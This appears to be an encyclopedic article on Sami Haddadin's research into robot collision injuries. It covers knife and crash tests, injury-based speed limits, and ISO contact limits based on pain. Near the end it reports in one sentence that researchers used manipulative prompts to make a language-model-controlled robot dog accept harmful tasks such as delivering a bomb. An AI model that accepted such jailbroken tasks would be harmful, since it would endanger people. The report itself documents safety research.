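The researchers were surprised that control could to some extent manage a stab that might be lethal, when it could not soften a blunt impact that was very unlikely to threaten life. They then stabbed and cut pig tissue and assessed the countermeasures by how much they reduced the injury. The 2008 abstract already reports "high performance" of detection and reaction with sharp tools. Even a successful reaction begins only after the tool has touched the body, so this does not guarantee protection against every stab.

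DLR also ran a test on a volunteer's arm, which attracted attention outside robotics. In May 2010, the technology news site Slashdot published a post titled *Robot With Knives Used In Robotics Injury Study*, which listed the silicone, the pig's leg and the human arm, and added, "Volunteer, really?!" The website RobAid covered the experiments in *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea*.

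### From injury data to a speed limit

Collision detection limits the harm after contact has begun. A fast, hard impact ends too soon for this to help, so designers have to reduce its force beforehand by padding the arm, making it lighter or lowering its speed. In November 2012, the journal paper *On making robots understand safety* proposed a motion supervisor, a program that limits the arm's speed according to the injury a collision would cause.

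For each place on the robot that might hit someone, the supervisor takes into account the speed, the shape of the surface and the reflected inertia in the direction of motion. It uses injury data to determine how fast a part with that shape and inertia may move before it causes more harm than the designers permit. If the planned movement is faster, the supervisor slows it down. The limit changes during the movement because reflected inertia changes as the arm bends.

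The fracture data from 2009 can illustrate the principle for one body part and one kind of contact. In the spring model, peak force is proportional to speed, so the formula also works in reverse. If the bone breaks at a force *F_frac*, the highest permissible speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{frac}}{\sqrt{K\mu}}$$

with *K* as the stiffness of the contact and *μ* as the effective mass that the spring model assigns to robot and head together. For a clamped head, *μ* is simply the robot's reflected inertia. The LWR-III has a reflected inertia of 4 kg, so for a clamped upper jaw the limit is 660 divided by the square root of 100,000 × 4, which is about 1.0 m/s. That agrees with the speed Haddadin and colleagues considered safe on the basis of their simulation. The same calculation for the other robots, with a head of 4 kg, gives these limits:

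| Robot's weight | Reflected inertia | Speed limit, free head (calculated) | Speed limit, clamped head (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg (LWR-III) | 4 kg | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 54 kg, without breakaway mount | 12 kg | 1.2 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 1.1 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 1.0 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

By this measure, the 0.25 m/s limit in ISO 10218 happens to suit the 235 kg robot and a clamped jaw. It is four times stricter than necessary for the LWR-III and five times too fast for the largest robot. The example leaves out the force of motors that keep pushing after contact, and it applies only to a blunt surface. A pointed tool can pierce the skin at forces far too small to break a bone, so the 2012 method includes the shape of the contact.

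A speed limit based on injury data does not require the robot to react quickly, so it also covers the hard head impacts that collision detection cannot soften. But the limit depends on the accuracy of those data, and it can be wrong if the robot picks up a tool they do not cover. Collision detection is also still needed when a robot slowly clamps a person, because speed then has little effect on the force.

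The supervisor came after the 2011 thesis, and the later book has no chapter on it. *Injury Biomechanics and Safety*, a Technical University of Munich web page on this research, lists a conference paper from the same year titled *A truly safely moving robot has to know what injury it may cause*. Its authors include Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Antonio Bicchi, one of the early advocates of springy joints. The knowledge in the title is a stored relation between inertia, speed, shape and injury. This is closer to Asimov's robots than a fixed limit is, because the robot adjusts its movement to the expected harm, but people still decide beforehand which injuries are acceptable.

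### Springs in the joints

Haddadin and colleagues had found that springy joints help to protect the robot, but that the energy stored in them can drive the link faster than the motor could. For example, a link with a reflected inertia of 4 kg moving at 2 m/s has a kinetic energy of 8 J. If a spring adds another 8 J, the speed rises to 2.8 m/s and the HIC becomes about 2.4 times as high.

Springs also do not limit the force on a trapped person. If the robot has no collision detection, its controller responds to the obstacle by raising the motor torque, and the spring stretches until it transmits the full force. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that a very compliant arm needs additional control and planning measures to stay safe during fast movements.

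Lens and von Stryk (2012) independently reached a similar conclusion about a different design in *Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction for a Series Elastic, Tendon-Driven Robot Arm*. They examined the BioRob, a lightweight arm that moves its joints with tendons and springs. They estimated the worst-case impact and clamping forces without collision detection and included the energy stored in the springs, which they regarded as a possible threat. Neither group rejected elastic joints, but both objected to treating softness as sufficient proof of safety.

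### The robotic co-worker

DLR brought these measures together in what Haddadin calls the robotic co-worker, a robot that works continuously beside people in a factory. *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments*, by Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues, describes a controller that makes the arm behave like a mass on a spring with a damper, so that it gives way when someone pushes it. The controller also grades each contact by severity and selects a reaction based on what the robot is doing. In one example, the robot reacts differently when it is moving freely than when it is working close to an object, where some contact is expected.

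The system also tries to avoid collisions. Its motion planner recalculates the path 500 times a second and treats a nearby obstacle as a virtual force that pushes the arm away. The planner includes real contact forces in the same calculation, so after hitting something the arm can back off and look for another way to its goal. Avoidance alone is not enough. According to Haddadin and colleagues, people generally move about ten times as fast as a typical geared robot, so a person can step into the arm's path before it gets away. A robot co-worker also sometimes has to touch people or let them guide it.

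KUKA built the yielding control and the collision detection into its commercial version of the LWR-III. KUKA's LBR iiwa, ABB's YuMi and the arm made by Haddadin's company, Franka Emika, later used the momentum observer or methods based on it. The more elaborate reactions have spread more slowly. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, including Haddadin, write that industry now uses collision detection routinely, but that its robots mostly just stop when they detect a collision.

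## Reception in robotics and in the debate on AI safety, 2010 to 2026

In May 2010, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger presented the knife tests at a robotics conference in Alaska, and the general press reported on them within days. According to *Researchers study knife-wielding robots (w/ Video)* (2010), on the science news site PhysOrg, Haddadin himself volunteered to put his arm in front of the blade, with the collision detection switched on. The researchers had reservations about ever training household robots to use knives. In Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, Haddadin said he wanted to understand how injuries happen so that he could find the best design and behaviour for a robot.

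Other coverage was more flippant. Popular Science's *In Pioneering Study, German Robots Given the Chance to Stab Humans* (2010) welcomed safety systems for robots "too dumb to recognize Asimov's Laws" but advised readers to carve their own steak. Assembly Magazine's *Robot Knows When It Hits a Person* (2008) had already joked about Asimov, picturing him spinning in his grave because Haddadin's robot regularly hit its maker in the face. Even the machine-ethics blog Moral Machines raised no ethical question about the knife tests. Its post *Robots With Knives* (2010) just passed on a report from the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

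Haddadin's thesis won the Georges Giralt PhD Award in 2012. euRobotics, an association of more than 250 companies and research institutions, gives the award each year for a robotics dissertation defended at a European university. Haddadin received it at the European Robotics Forum in Odense, Denmark, and later sat on the jury. The book version, *Towards Safe Robots*, seems to have received no independent reviews, though its publisher, Springer, advertises it as one of the most comprehensive treatments of the subject. Later researchers tend to cite Haddadin's journal and conference papers instead.

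### The contact limits in the international standards

In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It distinguishes "quasi-static" contact, in which a body part can be clamped, from "transient" contact, in which it can recoil. DLR had already distinguished clamping from free impact in its crash tests. The specification sets limits on force and pressure for both kinds of contact at 29 places on the body. These limits are in an annex that ISO labels "informative", which means they are guidance rather than requirements.

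The limits are based on pain. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that an unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and that the specification allows no injuries, however slight. Many of the values come from a University of Mainz study that measured pain thresholds in 100 healthy adults. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, commissioned the study. According to its *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the researchers slowly pressed a small, angular plunger against the body. Other values come from older literature, and Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary.

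In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) reconstruct how the specification derives a speed limit from a pain threshold. The formula is the one above for fractures, with the highest permitted force in place of the force that breaks the bone. For a brief impact, the specification doubles the permitted force everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

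The committee need not have taken the shared formula from Haddadin, since two masses on a spring are textbook mechanics. The specification's bibliography has nine entries, including the Mainz study and several other papers on pain, but none by Haddadin. His group at TUM says on its web page that it continuously passes its findings to the standards committees. This is evidence that the group has had contact with the committees, but not that any of his results shaped the limits.

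ISO revised its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report. Zanella and colleagues write that the revision incorporated the 2016 contact limits unchanged. But only an application can now count as collaborative, not a robot by itself. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots illustrated the difficulty at a 2016 conference by asking whether a robot with limited force is still acceptable when it handles a knife. Haddadin had made a similar complaint about the 2006 rules.

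Clamping remains a weak point of the specification, which lowers the permitted force for a trapped body part but still uses a formula that assumes the part can recoil. Zanella and colleagues argue that the formula should use an infinite body mass for clamped parts, as DLR's clamping calculations did. The difference is largest for light body parts. For a robot with 5.5 kg reflected inertia and a 0.6 kg hand, the specification's formula permits about 3.2 times the speed that the clamped formula does at the same force. For a 40 kg trunk, the factor is only 1.07.

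The specification also uses a crude rule that estimates the robot's mass as half the moving mass plus the payload. Kirschner, Haddadin and others tested this rule in 2021 and found it often too cautious, but not cautious enough in some postures. DLR's older figures also show errors in both directions. The rule gives at most 7 kg for the 14 kg LWR-III, whose reflected inertia in the head impacts was about 4 kg. For the 2,350 kg industrial robot, it gives at most 1,175 kg, while DLR's figure was 1,870 kg.

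### Should the limit be pain or injury?

Pain limits and fracture data lead to very different speed limits. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Panda, an arm made by Haddadin's company Franka Emika, whose mass is taken as 5.5 kg under the ISO rule. To stay below the pain limit for the face, the arm can move at about 0.15 m/s if the head is free, or 0.10 m/s by the stricter formula for a clamped head. For the same mass, the fracture data for the upper jaw give about 1.4 m/s for a free head and 0.9 m/s for a clamped one, roughly nine times as fast.

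The 2012 method in *On making robots understand safety* lets designers set the maximum at an injury much milder than a broken jaw, which nobody proposes as a limit for everyday use. Early studies cited by Behrens and colleagues found that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force that first causes pain. In the spring model, a robot could therefore move about three times as fast under a limit based on bruising as under one based on pain. Behrens and colleagues think pain limits will make collaborative robots slow, and they call for a debate on whether standards should also include the onset of injury.

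The main argument for basing limits on pain is that researchers can measure it safely in the people the limits protect. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, raising the load until the volunteer reported slight pain, and injured none of them. Injury data come mostly from cadavers, dummies and accident reconstructions, which reveal little about mild harm to living tissue. Pain also begins before injury in blunt contact, so a pain limit provides a safety margin. In addition, a robot may bump a factory worker many times a year. DGUV classes such contacts as unpleasant strain rather than injury, and wanted a criterion suited to that low level of strain.

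Pain is subjective and depends on a person's emotional state, and Behrens and colleagues found that it differs between men and women at some places on the body. Zanella and colleagues point out that injury thresholds vary less from person to person because they describe the failure of tissue. KAN (2014), a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, proposed a compromise in which standards would use pain research to set the upper end of the harmless range but define the categories by the measured physical load, not by the pain it causes.

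Laboratories also disagree about where pain begins. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with a control group of eleven people and found lower thresholds at 23 of 24 places on the body. On the abdomen, they measured 49 N/cm², compared with 335 in Mainz. They suspected a problem with the Mainz pressures, because the force measured in Mainz at the same place was only 36 N, about a tenth of what such a pressure implies. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also found that pain began below the ISO limits. But their volunteers could bear loads above those limits, and very few had minor bruises even at the highest loads they could bear.

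If these newer measurements are right, a contact within the ISO limits may hurt, though a blunt one is unlikely to injure. The limits are meant as pain limits, but they would then work better as protection against injury. DGUV (2019) had hoped that research at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, where Behrens works, would supply better values for the revision of ISO/TS 15066, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept the old values.

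### New injury data for edges and points

Researchers cannot use pain tests to determine how fast a robot may move with a screwdriver, because a sharp object may cut the skin before the volunteer can stop the test. The ISO limits therefore assume blunt contact. To study sharp contact, Haddadin's group in Munich returned to tests on animal tissue, this time for the hand, the body part that most often comes close to a collaborative robot.

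In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues report dropping weights of up to 8 kg onto clamped specimens at 0.2 to 2 m/s. The weights carried a thin metal sheet or one of two shapes from Haddadin's 2012 study, a wedge and a pointed tetrahedron. The researchers ran 351 impacts on pigs' dew claws, which resemble human fingers, and 117 on chicken drumsticks. They recorded whether each combination of mass, speed and shape left an imprint, cut the skin or damaged muscle or bone.

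They then used the results to set a real robot's speed. The arm pushed a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s against pig claws tied to a wall, in a posture with a reflected inertia of only 1.5 kg. It hit bone 16 times and left eight imprints but no open wounds. With the edge of an electronics board at 0.2 m/s, all 13 hits left imprints and none broke the skin. These tests put the 2012 idea of an injury-based speed limit into practice, although they covered only two tools and one robot posture.

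A second study covered hands that are free to move. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, used two pendulums, one carrying a pig's foot and the other acting as a robot of 3 to 9 kg. In 720 impacts, six of which they discarded, they counted 333 skin cuts and 19 deeper injuries to tendon or bone. Speed made the greatest difference:

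| Shape | Effective mass of the struck limb | Skin cuts, speeds up to 2 m/s | Skin cuts, speeds up to 1 m/s | Skin cuts, speeds up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 2.6 kg | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Wedge | 6.4 kg | 31.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Pointed tetrahedron | 2.6 kg | 54.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Pointed tetrahedron | 6.4 kg | 62.7% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| Thin sheet | 2.6 kg | 40.6% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Thin sheet | 6.4 kg | 39.6% | 6.3% | 0% |

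Injury required masses and speeds more than twice as high as in the clamped tests. The two papers agree less on what is safe for a clamped hand. The first concludes that impacts below 0.5 m/s seem feasible without open wounds, while the second notes that speeds from 0.25 m/s easily cut the skin in those tests. A designer would need to look up the exact mass and shape rather than rely on a single speed.

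Neither data set is ready to be a standard. The drop tests had only three repetitions per condition, so the researchers did no statistical analysis. Slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which toughens it, so human skin may be easier to cut. Dead tissue also does not bruise clearly. The group wants comparative tests on human tissue and a worldwide database. Both papers cite Haddadin's earlier articles as groundwork, but not the monograph.

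### The thread on LessWrong

The thesis was also shared on LessWrong, a web forum known for its discussions of the dangers of advanced AI. The thread, titled *Towards Safe Robots*, is undated, but its first post links to the university's 2011 online copy, so it dates from 2011 or later. The person who started the thread remarked that, despite the title, the work contained very little theory or philosophy.

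In the handful of comments that followed, one reader found the research interesting but grossly overhyped and called the reference to Asimov a "marketing gimmick". Another objected that Haddadin had posed safety in human-robot coexistence as a fundamental question but then answered a mechanical one, and wrote that Asimov "wasn't concerned with trajectory planning". A defender replied that keeping industrial machines from mangling people is a perfectly good subject for a doctorate, even if it does not address "AGI friendliness", meaning whether a machine with general intelligence would have goals compatible with human welfare. Someone else guessed that the Asimov reference was a joke by an engineer who thought of robots only as narrow industrial machines.

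The complaint about the title is partly fair, because Asimov's law governs what a robot decides to do. But "trajectory planning" is a poor description of a thesis that deals largely with what happens after a robot has hit someone. The guess that the title was a joke is at least plausible, because the phrase was first used as the title of a conference video. These are the opinions of a few people on a forum, and are weak evidence of how AI safety researchers in general regarded the work.

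Some AI researchers had already taken up the questions that the critics found missing from the thesis. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, a 1994 paper, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to define harm formally and how a software agent could avoid causing it without endless computation. They also asked what an agent should do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. The last question concerns the First Law's clause on inaction.

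### What "safe" means beyond the contact

Even for physical contact, safety depends on more than the robot. Zanella and colleagues point out that a person can run into a stationary robot, and that an operator could satisfy the standards by leaving the robot switched off. In the standards, "safe" therefore means that the remaining risk is acceptable while the machine does useful work.

Haddadin later joined a much broader discussion as a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in 2018. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 and defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Its seven requirements include technical robustness and safety, but also privacy, transparency, fairness, human oversight and accountability. A robot arm that meets every contact limit could fail them if its cameras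 recorded workers without a proper legal basis. The guidelines also contain no speed limit for the arm. Haddadin's membership is the only evident connection between them and his injury research.

In robots that run on learned models, a neural network takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces the movements. Engineers cannot tell in advance what the network will do in a new situation, so a limit that works whatever the network outputs becomes more valuable. For example, they can place a cap on speed or force between the network and the motors.

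Zanella and colleagues describe one such safeguard, the energy tank, which is a budget in the control software for all the energy the controller gives the robot. When the budget runs out, the controller can add no more energy. Researchers have combined an energy tank with a controller that learns by trial and error, and the limit held both during and after learning. But a controller with a large budget can still release a dangerous amount of energy in a short time, so engineers have to limit power too. Zanella and colleagues add that current methods are often specific to one task, which makes them hard to combine with AI controllers.

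Humanoid robots can fall over, a hazard that a bolted-down arm does not have. An emergency stop that cuts the power halts an arm but can make a humanoid collapse. If a rigid, uniform body 1.7 m tall topples from upright with its feet in place, its top is moving at 3.8 m/s when it has dropped to 1.2 m, about the height of a seated person's head. That is almost twice the speed of the LWR-III's fastest impact on the dummy. For a 60 kg robot, the effective mass at the top would be about 20 kg, by the same rule as for the door pushed at its edge. A real humanoid may step or crouch to break its fall, but limiting the speed of its arms does not prevent a fall. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

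Contact limits also do not cover the purpose of a movement. A robot that slowly pours a cleaning chemical into a drinking glass stays within every limit on force, speed and energy. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used manipulative prompts to get a robot dog controlled through a language model to accept harmful tasks, including delivering a bomb, which it could have done at walking pace without touching anyone.

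When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it relied on conventional safety controllers for collisions and contact forces. It treated the recognition of dangerous instructions and situations as a separate problem, and published a data set called ASIMOV to test models on it. DLR's experiments had left that judgement to people. There is no clear evidence that Haddadin's monograph influenced this work, although both titles refer to Asimov's stories. A model that passes the test can still get the position of a hand wrong, so the robot still needs contact limits.
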